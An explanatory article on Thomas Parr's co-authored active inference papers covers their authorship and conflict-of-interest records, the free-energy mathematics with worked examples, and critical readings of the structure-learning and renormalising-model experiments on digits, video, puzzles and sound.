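# Thomas Parr's co-authored work on scale-free active inference and structure learning

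## Parr's part in the papers and the model they share

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perceiving, learning and acting all serve to make an agent's model of the world fit what the agent observes. Karl Friston of University College London is its main developer. Thomas Parr, an Academic Clinical Fellow in Neurology at the University of Oxford, often writes with Friston. According to his IAI TV profile, Parr wrote the first comprehensive textbook on the theory with Friston and Giovanni Pezzulo.

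In two papers with Friston as first author, Parr and his co-authors try to turn active inference into a method for building artificial agents. Such an agent builds its own probabilistic model of the world, adds parts when the data justify them, and uses the model to plan. It uses neither neural networks nor backpropagation, the procedure that trains such networks by sending errors backwards through their layers. In *Supervised structure learning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023) ask how an agent could discover which parts its model needs, and test their answer on handwritten digits, simple moving shapes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that applications of active inference had mostly stayed small. To address this, they propose layered models that keep the same form at every scale, and apply them to images,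 video, sound and Atari-like games.

### The authorship record

Parr is eleventh of thirteen authors on *Supervised structure learning* (2023) and last of ten on *From pixels to planning* (2024). On both, Parr's only affiliation is Oxford's Nuffield Department of Clinical Neurosciences. Nine of the thirteen authors in 2023 and all nine of Parr's co-authors in 2024 list VERSES, an AI company in Los Angeles. *Biological Psychology* published the peer-reviewed version of the first paper in 2024, and *Frontiers in Network Physiology* published that of the second in 2025.

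*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, September 2025) describes an agent that learns a small arcade game from scratch. Parr is the second of its ten authors. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues), a preprint from December 2025, describes an agent that chooses its own experiments to find the rule behind a puzzle. Parr is the last of its seven authors. *Nature Communications* published the journal version in September 2026. On both papers, everyone but Parr again lists VERSES as an affiliation.

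Two of the journal articles include statements of who did what. In *From pixels to planning*, all ten authors claim conceptualization, formal analysis, and review and editing, and Friston alone also claims the original draft. In the arcade-game paper by Friston and colleagues, Friston alone claims the methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation and first draft, while Parr shares conceptualization and editing with the rest. Neither statement credits Parr with a task that the other co-authors lack, so the statements don't show which ideas, if any, came from Parr in particular. Author order doesn't show this either.

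The conflict-of-interest statements differ more. In the *Frontiers* article, nine authors declare employment by VERSES, and the remaining author, who must be Parr, declares no commercial or financial relationship that might count as a conflict. The article lists Parr's funding as an Academic Clinical Fellowship from the NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research. Parr, Friston and Dimitrije Marković also disclose that they sat on a Frontiers editorial board at the time. Three months later, in *Entropy*, all ten authors declared no conflicts in the arcade-game paper, although nine of them still gave VERSES as an affiliation.

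In an earlier paper, *Generalised free energy and active inference* (2019), Parr and Friston compared two ways of scoring plans whose outcomes have not happened yet, one of which treats future observations as further unknowns to infer. A 2020 synthesis, led by Lancelot Da Costa and co-authored by Parr, set out the mathematics for models with a finite list of states. The 2024 paper relies on its account of how a plan's score breaks down into objectives familiar from statistics and machine learning. The 2022 textbook supplies the general theory, including the division of labour between inferring, learning and selecting described at the end of this section.

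### States, outcomes and paths

All four papers use the same kind of generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce observations. It derives from the partially observed Markov decision process, a standard tool for planning under uncertainty. In such a process, the world is in a hidden state, the agent sees only outcomes that depend on that state, and the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action.

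Friston and colleagues replace the action in the ordinary model with a *path*, a hidden variable that specifies which transition rule is moving the states. The agent controls some paths but not others. For a lift, the state is the floor it is on, the outcome is the number on the lobby display, and the path is rising, sinking or standing still. Someone waiting in the lobby has to infer both the floor and the path, while someone inside can set the path by pressing a button. In their 2023 paper, Friston and colleagues compare the state and path to position and momentum in physics, with action as a force that changes the momentum.

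The change lets a model represent things that move on their own. Because one path can lead to another, the model can also represent movement that follows rules. The change also allows the stacking that the 2024 paper depends on, in which a state in one model can set the starting state and path of another model below it.

Five tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, specify the whole model.

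| Tensor | What it holds | In the lift |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | The probability of each outcome in each hidden state | How often the display reads 3 when the lift is on floor 3 |
| **B** | The probability of each next state, with a separate table for each path | Under "rising", floor 3 leads to floor 4 |
| **C** | The probability of each path | Whether a rising lift goes on rising |
| **D** | The probability of each starting state | Where the lift tends to be when one walks in |
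| **E** | The probability of each starting path | Whether it is already moving |

These papers write the agent's preferences as a small *c*, whereas the 2022 textbook writes them as C. The large **C** in these papers concerns paths. States can also split into *factors*, such as what an object is and where it is, and outcomes into *modalities*, such as sight and the felt position of the eyes. A policy is then a combination of controllable paths, one for each factor concerned, rather than the sequence of actions that a reader from elsewhere in AI might expect.

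The agent has to learn the numbers in these tensors, and it stores what it has learned as Dirichlet counts, which are running tallies of how often a state and an outcome have occurred together. Suppose someone checks every morning whether the pavement is wet, and finds it wet after nine of ten rainy nights and one of ten dry nights. Dividing the wet and dry counts for each kind of night by their total gives the likelihood tensor **A**, in which the probability of wet pavement after rain is 0.9.

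The raw counts also encode the model's confidence. Counts of 90 wet and 10 dry pavements after rain give the same 0.9 probability of a wet pavement as counts of 9 and 1. But one more dry pavement after rain lowers that probability to 0.82 with the smaller counts and only to 0.89 with the larger ones.

### Variational free energy

An agent with such a model has to work backwards, from what it sees to what caused it. Its answer is a "belief", which in this literature is just a probability distribution. The exact answer is often too expensive to compute, so the agent looks for the belief $Q$ that minimises variational free energy:

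$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(s,u,a)\,\|\,P(s,u,a)]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln P(o\mid s,u,a)]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Here $s$ is the state, $u$ the path, $a$ the parameters encoded by the Dirichlet counts, and $o$ the outcome. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Complexity is therefore how far the agent's beliefs have moved from what it believed before. Accuracy is how well the new beliefs predict what the agent saw.

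The pavement example shows the trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Suppose rain and a dry night are equally likely beforehand, the likelihoods are fixed at their learned values, and the pavement is wet. Staying at fifty-fifty adds no complexity but gives an accuracy of −1.204 nats (a nat is the unit of information when one uses natural logarithms), so $F$ is 1.204. Becoming certain that it rained improves accuracy to −0.105 but raises complexity to 0.693, so $F$ is about 0.80. $F$ is lowest, at 0.693, when one assigns rain a probability of 0.9, as Bayes' rule prescribes. Complexity is then 0.368 and accuracy is −0.325.

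That last figure is also $-\ln 0.5$, the surprise of a wet pavement under this model. Free energy can never fall below the surprise, and equals it when the belief is exactly right. Minimising $F$ therefore improves the belief and yields an estimate of how well the model as a whole accounts for the data. The 2023 and 2024 papers both mistakenly state that free energy is zero when the belief is exact. In fact, the divergence from the true posterior is zero, as Friston and colleagues correctly write in the December 2025 preprint. Many machine-learning papers report the same quantity with its sign reversed, as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

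The agent treats its beliefs about states, paths and parameters as independent of one another, $Q(s,u,a) = Q(s)\,Q(u)\,Q(a)$. This approximation keeps the sums tractable and splits updating into separate steps for inference, planning and learning.

### Expected free energy

Variational free energy needs an observation to work on, so it cannot rank futures in which nothing has been observed yet. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, give this as the reason for a second quantity, expected free energy, which averages over the outcomes that a policy might bring. For a single step ahead along path $u$ it is

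$$G(u) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o\mid u)\,\|\,P(o\mid c)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[-\ln Q(o\mid s,u)]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[D_{KL}[Q(a\mid s,o,u)\,\|\,Q(a\mid s,u)]\big]}_{\text{novelty}}$$

and lower is better.

*Risk* is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. A commuter who wants to be punctual can express this preference as an expectation of arriving on time on 95% of mornings. Taking a train that is on time 90% of the time then has a risk of 0.02 nats, while taking a bus that is on time 60% of the time has a risk of 0.56 nats.

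*Ambiguity* is how unpredictable the outcome would be even if one knew the state. A broken arrivals board that flashes random times is ambiguous because knowing how far away the bus is doesn't help predict what the board will show.

*Novelty* is the information the agent expects to gain about the parameters, and it counts in a policy's favour. The commuter has taken the train hundreds of times and would learn little about its punctuality from another ride, but would learn a good deal about the punctuality of a tram line that opened last week by riding it once.

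The formula also implicitly accounts for information about the present state. Risk plus ambiguity equals the expected cost of the outcomes minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states, so glancing at a working departures board lowers $G$ even before the commuter goes anywhere. The formula therefore includes a trade-off between exploring and exploiting without a separate bonus for curiosity.

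The agent turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes policies with lower $G$ more probable. If the train and the bus differed only in risk, and the commuter had no habit either way, the train would get a probability of about 0.63.

The modeller sets the agent's preferences. In the puzzle of the 2026 paper, Friston and colleagues set relative log probabilities of 0 for no feedback, 2 for "correct" and −6 for "incorrect", so the agent expects, before it starts, to be right 88% of the time and wrong 0.03% of the time. They compare specifying these numbers to defining a value function. In this respect, the method is closer to reinforcement learning, where a designer supplies a reward, than its vocabulary of beliefs suggests. The larger difference is that $G$ depends on what the agent is unsure of, and so changes as the agent learns.

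Expected free energy can also score a model's parameters, independently of any particular policy. Without preferences, it reduces to the negative of the *mutual information* between states and outcomes, which measures how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the observation. This can be calculated from the Dirichlet counts. Dividing the pavement tally by its grand total of 20, instead of column by column, gives the joint probabilities of weather and pavement, which yield a mutual information of 0.368 nats. If the pavement were always wet after rain and never otherwise, the score would be 0.693, the maximum for two equally likely states. If its wetness were unrelated to the weather, the score would be zero. The 0.368 matches the complexity from the earlier sum because mutual information is the average distance that an observation moves the belief, and here a wet and a dry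 pavement move it equally far. Preferring high mutual information therefore means preferring models in which each hidden state produces distinctive observations.

### Three nested tasks

An agent built this way has to resolve three nested kinds of unknown. The fastest task is inferring states, such as whether it rained last night. Learning parameters, such as how reliably rain leaves the pavement wet, is slower. The agent keeps a running count of what it observes under each state, and each morning it divides the new observation between the states according to their inferred probabilities. If it sees a wet pavement and infers rain with probability 0.9, it adds 0.9 to the count of wet pavements after rain and 0.1 to the count after a dry night.

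The slowest task is selecting structure. Suppose a street-cleaning lorry also wets the pavement every Tuesday, after cloudless nights. However long the agent adjusts its two columns, the column for dry nights will only get vaguer, because the model lacks a third state. *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2020), which Parr co-authored, had already presented all three tasks as minimising variational free energy over three timescales, with structure changing when the mappings learned so far cannot account for new observations. In 2023, Friston and colleagues narrowed the third task to choosing, with each new observation, whether to enlarge the model or leave it as it is.

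## Growing a model one observation at a time

In the 2020 structure-learning paper by Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, the agent started with a fixed number of blank hidden states and "expanded" its model by starting to use one of them. Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues objected in *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* (2022) that this is ordinary parameter learning, because the number of states never changes. They proved that such an agent must fail once the world has more categories than the model has states. Either two categories share a state, as when a child takes ducks and geese for one kind of bird, or some category never gets a state.

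In their 2023 method, Friston and colleagues compare the current model at each step with versions that have an extra state, path or factor, and keep whichever scores best. They call this *active selection* because they treat the choice between models as an action and score it partly by expected free energy.

### The test for growth

An enlarged model must explain the new observation better than the present model does. The present model assigns the observation to whichever of its states fits best, while the enlarged model assigns it to a state the agent has never encountered. Variational free energy gives the log probability of the observation under each model.

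The enlarged model must also do no worse on expected free energy. For an agent without preferences, this means that mutual information may not fall, so a new part may not blur the relation between hidden states and observations. With $m$ for the present model and $m^+$ for the enlarged one, the log odds in favour of growth are

$$\ln\frac{P(m^+\mid o)}{P(m\mid o)} = \underbrace{\ln P(o\mid m^+)-\ln P(o\mid m)}_{\text{gain in evidence}} + \underbrace{G(m)-G(m^+)}_{\text{gain in mutual information}}$$

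Friston and colleagues print the second term with a sign that would favour models with higher expected free energy, which contradicts the prior they state two equations earlier. The version above follows that prior. Their pseudocode applies the two terms one after the other instead of adding them, so a large gain in evidence cannot make up for a loss of mutual information.

Consider a one-pixel world and a model with one state, which has been paired with a single observation, "black". Every state starts with a count for each outcome, 1/16 in this example, so the counts are now 1.0625 for black and 0.0625 for white. If the next observation is white, the existing state gives it a probability of 0.0625/1.125, or 0.056. A new state, which has only its starting counts, gives it 0.5, which is nine times as much, a gain of 2.2 nats. Once the new state's counts include this observation, one state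 nearly always produces black and the other nearly always white, so mutual information rises from 0 to about 0.48 nats and the model grows.

If the next observation is instead black again, the existing state gives it a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for a new state. A second state would also just duplicate the first, and mutual information would stay at zero. So the model keeps its one state and adds 1 to the count for black.

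A smaller starting count would strengthen the case for a new state. At 1/64, the value used in the Tower of Hanoi experiment below, the existing state would give white a probability of only 0.015. Friston and colleagues say that smaller counts make a model more "impressionable".

The 2023 procedure also does not revise its earlier decisions by merging or splitting states, although Rutar and colleagues list both among the changes that real structure learning should allow. If one state already covers both ducks and geese, later evidence can lead to a new state but cannot divide the old state's counts between the two birds.

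### Handwritten digits

Friston and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They treated each pixel as a separate outcome, black or white, and read shades of grey as probabilities of black. After smoothing the images slightly, they kept the 512 most informative of the 784 pixels. They also gave the model the digit label for each image, so it only had to learn the number of *styles* in which people write each digit.

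The procedure went through the first 2,048 examples of each digit and assigned each image to an existing style or created a new one. An extra term encoded the assumption that a digit has up to 128 styles, so that with $n$ existing styles, the next image shows one of them with probability $n/128$. This term favours a new style by 4.8 nats when there is one existing style and is neutral when there are 64. At 128 it rules out new styles, so the modeller does set a limit on this task, though a generous one.

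Most digits ended up with about 50 common styles and a tail of rare ones that turned up once or twice. About 16 styles covered most examples of "1", while "8" needed the most styles.

The model classified about 96% of images correctly. Deep learning exceeds 99%, so the model made at least roughly four times as many mistakes. The main text gives the 96% result for 10,000 test images, but the plot's caption describes the 20,480 training images. If the caption is right, the result doesn't measure how well the model handles new handwriting.

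The model provides a useful measure of its own reliability. Free energy estimates how probable an image is given what the model has learned about digits, so it flags scrawls that hardly look like digits. Among the few thousand images rated most probable, accuracy reached 100%.

Friston and colleagues then pruned the model by *Bayesian model reduction*, which asks whether a simpler model would have explained the same data better. It needs only the counts before and after learning, and never has to go back to the data. If $a$ stands for the prior counts, $a'$ for the prior counts of the simpler model and $n$ for the counts added during learning, then

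$$\frac{P(o\mid a')}{P(o\mid a)} = \frac{\mathcal{B}(a'+n)\,/\,\mathcal{B}(a')}{\mathcal{B}(a+n)\,/\,\mathcal{B}(a)}$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the beta function, a standard function of the counts. A ratio above 1 favours the simpler model. Suppose the pavement has been wet after all nine rainy nights so far, and the agent began with counts of one wet and one dry. That prior gives nine wet mornings in a row a probability of 1/10. A model in which rain always wets the pavement gives them a probability of 1, so the ratio is 10, and deleting the "dry" entry improves the log evidence by 2.3 nats. A single dry morning after rain would have ruled the deletion out.

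On the digits, pruning removed 65,448 of 2,336,768 parameters, just under 3%. The log evidence rose by 5.53 nats per pixel, but accuracy increased only from 96.12% to 96.14%, or two more correctly classified images out of 10,000.

### Discrete and continuous models

Friston and colleagues say the method trails deep learning on this easy task because their discrete model does not represent distance. A convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images, is designed to group neighbouring pixels and to treat a slightly shifted stroke as the same stroke. The discrete model treats pixels as an unordered list, so scrambling the pixels of every smoothed image in the same way would not change how well it learns. A "7" shifted two pixels to the right may therefore count as another style.

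Parr and his co-authors offer a second explanation in a footnote. Their model combines all aspects of a digit's appearance in a single list of styles, whereas separate factors for rotation, stroke width and position could have been shared across all ten digits. This explanation seems at least as important as the first, because structure learning is supposed to find such factors. Here the modellers fixed the factors in advance, and the method only determined how many states one of them should have.

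The designer of a discrete model doesn't have to choose a network architecture or use differentiable functions, which backpropagation requires. A person can see what each state stands for, and the Dirichlet counts provide the measure of confidence needed to compare models. However, a discrete model needs many more states and parameters, and it learns slowly from images. The program takes about an hour to learn from 10,000 digits because it infers the cause of each image separately. Friston and colleagues say that the choice between discrete and continuous models should depend on the evidence for each, and they don't claim that discrete models are better in general. They also suggest extending their procedure to continuous models.

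### Shapes that move

In the second experiment, the model also had to find the factors. Three shapes could move one pixel at a time on a 9 by 9 grid, reappearing on the opposite side when they crossed an edge. The observations came in pairs so that the agent could see whether anything had moved.

The lesson began with one shape standing still in each of nine vertical positions. No existing state could explain a new position, so the agent added states until it had nine. The shape then moved up and down. Only the transitions between positions were new, so the agent added paths. When the shape appeared in a new horizontal position, no existing state or path could explain it, so the agent added a new factor. After the same lesson for horizontal movement, the agent saw two new shapes and added a third factor.

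The agent recovered the structure that had generated the pictures without being told that "what" and "where" are separate. Two factors each had nine positions and three paths (staying still and moving in either direction), and the third had three shapes and no movement.

But the agent had seen only 19 of the 243 combinations of shape and position, because the lesson introduced each new factor with the earlier ones held at their first state. It had never seen the first shape in the middle of the grid, or the other two shapes anywhere but their starting point.

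Friston and colleagues therefore let the agent move the shapes itself. To learn what a shape looks like at some position, the agent has to know that the shape is there, which would normally require recognising the picture. Instead, it can work out the position because it knows the starting point and what each movement does. At first, the agent chose its moves mainly for novelty, and it had visited every position by trial 128 at the latest. Each shape also earned a reward near a particular position. By about trial 300, the agent moved each shape to its rewarded position and left it there.

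### The Tower of Hanoi

In the third experiment, the agent had to rearrange three coloured balls on three towers, moving only the top ball of a tower. This is easier than the traditional Tower of Hanoi, which also forbids putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The teaching sequence showed every arrangement and then every allowed move.

The text gives the number of arrangements the agent used to explain the sequence as 380, but the figure shows 60. Counting gives 60, since there are six orders for the balls and ten ways to divide three places among three towers. The agent also found seven paths, one for doing nothing and six for moving a ball from one tower to another.

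Some entries in the model's transition tables were still vague after the lesson, so it moved balls about for a while with no goal, favouring the moves with the least certain outcomes. Friston and colleagues then set it 100 problems that needed between one and five moves. It solved all of them when it planned five moves ahead. It solved about 40% of the four-move problems when planning two moves ahead and about 85% when planning four.

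There are 60 arrangements and at most six moves from each, so an exhaustive search would solve any of these problems immediately. The perfect score is therefore better evidence that the agent had learned the rules of movement correctly than that it plans well.

### What the teacher supplies

The word "supervised" in the paper's title covers more than the digit labels. In the other two experiments, a teacher provides no labels but decides the order of events. States must come before movements, and all the movements of one factor must come before the next factor. Each new factor must appear while the earlier ones are in their first state. Once a factor has movements, the procedure no longer considers new states for it, so if a tenth row of the grid first appeared at that point, the agent would have to represent it as something other than a tenth row.

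The teacher also has to know the model's structure in advance. Friston and colleagues generate the training observations with a routine that takes a finished model and steps through its factors one by one. They describe the outcome as duplicating a model through observations alone. This is an achievement, since the learner never sees the original's tensors, but it falls short of discovering the structure of a world that nobody has yet described.

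Friston and colleagues concede that the set-up "may seem a little contrived", but reply that the world supplies much of the order. People usually see a thing for a while before it moves, and watch it move before something else takes its place. No one could learn about motion from shuffled video frames, so any learner depends on order to some extent. They conclude that structure learning is really a problem of structure *teaching*, and suggest that an agent might one day compare curricula by their expected free energy.

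The reply works for the broad sequence of states and then movements, but less well for the stricter rules, as Friston and colleagues partly acknowledge. A dog does not run through all its movements before a cat appears, and the cat need not appear where the dog was first seen. None of the three experiments changes the order to test how much disorder the method can tolerate.

### Choosing which observations to make

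In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, the December 2025 preprint, Friston and colleagues give the agent more control over what it observes. The agent starts with a list of rival models and chooses actions whose results should distinguish between them. To make it do this, they add a term to expected free energy for the information the agent expects to gain about which model is right. This term takes little computation because Bayesian model reduction can score every model from the same set of counts.

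The agent is tested on a guessing game with three coloured balls. It can look at only one ball at a time and has to name a colour. The colour of the centre ball determines which ball's colour is the correct answer: the left ball's if the centre is red, the centre ball's if it is green, and the right ball's if it is blue. The agent doesn't know this rule and is told only whether each answer was correct.

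If each combination of balls, glance and answer could be right or wrong independently of the others, there would be $2^{432}$ possible rules. Friston and colleagues cut these down to 81 (including a few duplicates) by assuming that the colour of some ball always indicates which ball to match. The agent begins by treating all 81 as equally probable. While it is learning, it has no preference for being right, since a wrong answer can be just as informative. It commits to a rule and starts trying to answer correctly only once the log odds in that rule's favour pass 16 nats, or nearly nine million to one.

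| What the agent seeks information about | Average trials to find the rule | Average score (correct minus incorrect answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball colours, parameters and rival rules | 19.4 | 150 |
| Ball colours only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| Nothing | No rule found within 64 trials in about half the games | 51 |

Over 64 games, seeking information clearly helped. But the averages don't isolate the effect of the new term, because the comparison in the second row also removes curiosity about parameters. The evidence for the new term alone is a single game in which an agent without it still could not decide between two rules after 32 trials. The figure of 19.4 trials is also well above the minimum. Seven yes-or-no answers could in principle pick out one rule from 81, and the agent can give up to five answers in a trial, although it must also spend some moves finding out the colours.

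In one game, the agent committed to the wrong rule after six trials. Friston and colleagues treat this as an error that jumping to conclusions occasionally causes. But if odds of nine million to one were accurate, even one such mistake in 64 games would be extremely unlikely, so the agent's probabilities are probably too extreme.

A more general result also limits what one can infer from the game. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, studied how much reward an agent loses while it learns. An action's novelty falls inversely with the number of times the agent has tried it, while the error in its estimated value falls inversely with only the square root of that number. The agent can therefore stop exploring while its estimate is still poor, and in some environments it gives up the best action for good. Taking the square root of the novelty term fixes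 this, but the agent then has no advantage over standard methods when the reward is fixed. It does have an advantage over methods tuned to a particular reward when the goals change in response to its past actions.

The three-ball agent avoids the trap by ignoring its preferences until it has settled on a rule. Another finding by Kandemir and Çelikok is that when an agent is also learning which situations to treat as the same, curiosity about what each state looks like can draw it to a worse action merely because that action produces many different observations. They conclude that such an agent does better when it judges its groupings by how well they predict value.

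Friston and colleagues designed the three-ball agent with a harder test in mind, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. They say their method addresses only a small part of that test. Their agent starts with a model of the balls, their colours and positions, and the effects of looking and answering. It has to learn only the rule that makes an answer correct, and doesn't have to build the rest of the model from pixels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this general-purpose model has since scored 62.7% on the benchmark when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had to work out the objects and mechanics of each game as well as the goal.

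## Building one model across scales of space and time

In the digit and Tower of Hanoi experiments, one state stood for a whole style of writing or a whole arrangement of balls, so every new combination needed a new state. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues instead stack many small models into a *renormalising generative model*, or RGM. Every level has hidden states and paths and updates its beliefs by the same rules, and only the numbers in the tensors differ between levels. This is what they mean by "scale-free".

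### Coarse-graining in physics and in pixels

The name comes from the renormalisation group, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales. In a magnet, for example, each atom behaves like a tiny magnet that points up or down. A physicist can replace each small block of atoms with one larger magnet that points the way most of the block does. The new description has the same form as the old one, but with different values for how strongly neighbours influence each other, so the physicist can repeat the step. Friston and colleagues group neighbouring pixels and successive moments in time in a similar way.

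Friston and colleagues justify this by arguing that a random system can be coarse-grained in the same way if each of its parts interacts with only a few others, so a good model of it should have the same property. Even if they are right, square patches of pixels and pairs of video frames may not be the right blocks. They concede that a fuller treatment would derive the blocks from the dependencies between the parts. In *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, a detailed reconstruction of the method, Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026) still list a formal account of the link to physics as future work.

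### How the levels connect

In an RGM, the probabilities of the starting state (**D**) and starting path (**E**) depend on the state of the level above. In the lift example, a higher-level state might be "carrying people up to work", which would set the starting floor to the lobby and the path to rising. The lower model would then run through the floors by itself. The next state at the higher level, "coming back empty", would set the starting floor to the top and the path to descending.

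Higher levels change more slowly because each of their states covers more than one step of the level below. In the demonstrations, each state usually covers two steps, so a state at the third level lasts for four steps at the first. During inference, a level sends its prediction down, and the level below updates its beliefs twice before sending evidence back up. States at the second level therefore describe short sequences, and states at the third describe sequences of sequences.

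Each lower state has only one parent, which keeps the tables small. If a lower state and its parent each have ten possible values, the lower state's **D** table needs 100 entries. If four higher states with ten values each could influence it, the table would need 10 × 10⁴, or 100,000, entries.

The drawback is that the parents at each level must cover regions that don't overlap. The journal version of *From pixels to planning* notes a related limitation. An RGM can generate a picture of one object partly hiding another without representing how many objects there are, because it has learned what pixels look like around such edges. But because it doesn't represent the objects separately, it can't predict what the scene would look like with the hidden object in front.

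### Fast structure learning

The *fast structure learning* procedure builds an RGM from examples, level by level. The program first cuts every image into patches. It then applies singular value decomposition to each patch across all the training images. This standard technique finds a ranked list of patterns, such as a light upper half over a dark lower half, that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce the patch. The program keeps only the strongest patterns, at most 16 or 32 per patch, and rounds the amount of each to one of a few values (seven for the digits). For video, a patch also spans two successive frames, so the patterns include movement.

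After this, everything is discrete, and the program records what it encounters. Zaghw and colleagues give the example of a pair of binary variables that takes the values (0,0), (0,1), (0,1), (1,1). The first pattern becomes state 1 and the second becomes state 2. The third repeats the second, so it is also state 2, and the last becomes state 3. The sequence of states is therefore 1, 2, 2, 3.

The transitions are 1→2, 2→2 and 2→3. State 2 has two successors, so a single transition table cannot determine with certainty which one follows. The program must therefore use two paths, and it can put 1→2 and 2→2 under the first and 2→3 under the second.

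To move up a level, the program splits the sequence into the pairs 1, 2 and 2, 3, and summarises each pair by its starting state and path, giving "state 1, path 1" and "state 2, path 2". The next level treats these summaries as its observations, alongside those from neighbouring groups. Because the two summaries are distinct patterns, they become two new states with one transition between them, which reduces four time steps to two. Running the model downwards recovers the original sequence exactly, because the first new state generates 1, 2 and the second generates 2, 3. The program repeats these steps until a single group covers the whole image.

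Unlike active selection, this procedure does not test whether a new state is worth having. Friston and colleagues justify skipping this test by noting that mutual information is highest when every state produces a different pattern, and recording each distinct pattern once guarantees that.

Physicists coarse-grain a system to discard details that don't matter at larger scales. Fast structure learning loses some detail when it compresses and rounds the patches, but the levels above keep everything that remains. A group can never have more states than there are distinct training examples, so a model built from a few examples stays small, but it keeps growing with many varied ones. Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, say that the method is limited in scale because it yields a "quasi-lossless compression of the data". Da Costa is also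 a co-author of the 2024 paper. A later version groups pixels by mutual information instead of by position, so pixels that change together can share a parent. This removes the reliance on square patches, but the program still records every distinct pattern.

### Active learning

An RGM built this way gives no probability to anything it has not recorded. To let it learn from more examples, Friston and colleagues add a small count to every entry in its tables and then show it new data, which changes the counts but not the structure.

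They also make the model selective about what it learns. In these papers, *active learning* means admitting an update to the counts in proportion to how far it lowers expected free energy. For a model without preferences, that is how far the update raises mutual information, $I$. If $a$ stands for the present counts and $\Delta a$ for the proposed addition, the rule is

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + p\,\Delta a, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,[I(a+\Delta a)\,-\,I(a)]}}$$

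where $\alpha$ sets how strict the rule is. At 512, the value used for the digits, it often comes close to all or nothing.

The pavement tally of 20 mornings had a mutual information of 0.368 nats. One more wet morning after rain would raise this to 0.378, and with $\alpha$ at 512 the rule would add 0.99 of the observation to the counts. A dry morning after rain would lower it to 0.289, and the rule would add almost nothing.

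But dry mornings after rain do happen, and an agent that leaves them out will overestimate how reliably rain wets the pavement. Zaghw and colleagues note that the rule can reject a valid update. The problem shrinks as the counts grow, because a single observation then hardly changes the mutual information. While the counts are small, though, they no longer accurately record how often things happened, even though the model's confidence depends on them.

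### A second test on handwritten digits

For the MNIST digits, Friston and colleagues assumed that people write each digit in about a dozen ways, and built the structure from the first 13 examples of each. They enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and divided them into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Combining these four at a time leaves 16 groups, then four, then one. A final level links the ten digit labels to the 130 stored images. Building the structure took a few seconds on a personal computer.

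They then showed the model 10,000 training images, of which active learning kept about 20%. Mutual information levelled off after about 5,000 images, which gives a natural point to stop training.

The finished model classified 95.1% of images correctly, slightly below the 2023 model's accuracy of about 96%. On the half of the images it rated most probable, it was right 99.8% of the time. Friston and colleagues call this state-of-the-art accuracy "on a self-selected subset of test data".

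The 99.8% is not comparable to the scores usually reported for MNIST, which count every image. Most classifiers would score higher if they could skip the half they were least sure about. The two percentages imply that the model got only about 90.4% of the other half right. A fair comparison would let a neural network skip half the images too, but Friston and colleagues do not make one. The 99.8% does show that this model, like the 2023 one, is good at flagging its likely mistakes.

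It is also unclear, as in 2023, which images they scored. The main text gives results for 1,000 unseen test images, but the caption describes the 10,000 training images, and the journal version repeats the mismatch. If the text is right, 99.8% means one mistake in 500 images, so another two or three difficult images would have changed the figure noticeably. If the caption is right, neither percentage measures accuracy on new handwriting.

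Friston and colleagues decline to benchmark their methods, arguing that active inference aims to maximise model evidence, but they say it "should be self-evident" that the methods generally need fewer examples than existing machine learning. The model used only about 2,000 images, but the program had to examine all 10,000 to choose them. Without another method trained on the same images for comparison, the result doesn't show which needs fewer examples.

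Each patch has its own tables, so this model, like the 2023 one, cannot use what it learned about a stroke in one part of the image to recognize the same stroke in another. Sharing the tables across patches would have produced a discrete counterpart of a convolutional network. Friston and colleagues chose not to share them because patches near the edge of the image hardly vary, while those in the middle vary a lot.

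### Video, chaos and sound

The remaining demonstrations apply the same procedure to data that change over time. Two use short videos of birds. A third uses the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, originally a simplified description of convection. Friston and colleagues turned one solution into a video of a moving white ball. For sound, they replaced pixels with the strength of each frequency at each moment.

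| Training material | What the model stored | What it reproduced | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dove flapping its wings | Eight events per wingbeat | The wingbeat, and the rest of the picture when shown only one quarter | More repetitions |
| A robin feeding and preening | 16 events | The bird's movements during four missing frames | Nothing |
| The Lorenz system, 1,024 frames | 64 events | The ball's motion in a stretch of the training video | Further chaotic motion, made by switching between stored events |
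| Two calls of a crossbill, about 8 seconds | Eight events of about a second | Both calls, including the second when played its opening | Calls in varying order and length |
| Jazz piano, 36 seconds | 16 bars | The recording, in time with the original | Eight-bar halves in a varying order |

In all five cases, the model recognised or completed material from the same recording it was trained on. It filled in the missing three quarters of the dove by the sixth frame, which shows that it can retrieve a stored sequence from part of it, but not that it would cope with a different dove. Friston and colleagues themselves call such models "necessarily brittle" because they do not recognise new events.

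The birdsong varies because the recording stopped after the eighth event. The model had no record of what follows that event, so it treated all the events as equally likely to come next. It then jumped back to a random point, which produced calls of different lengths. Friston and colleagues say the result is indistinguishable from a real bird, but they report no listening test.

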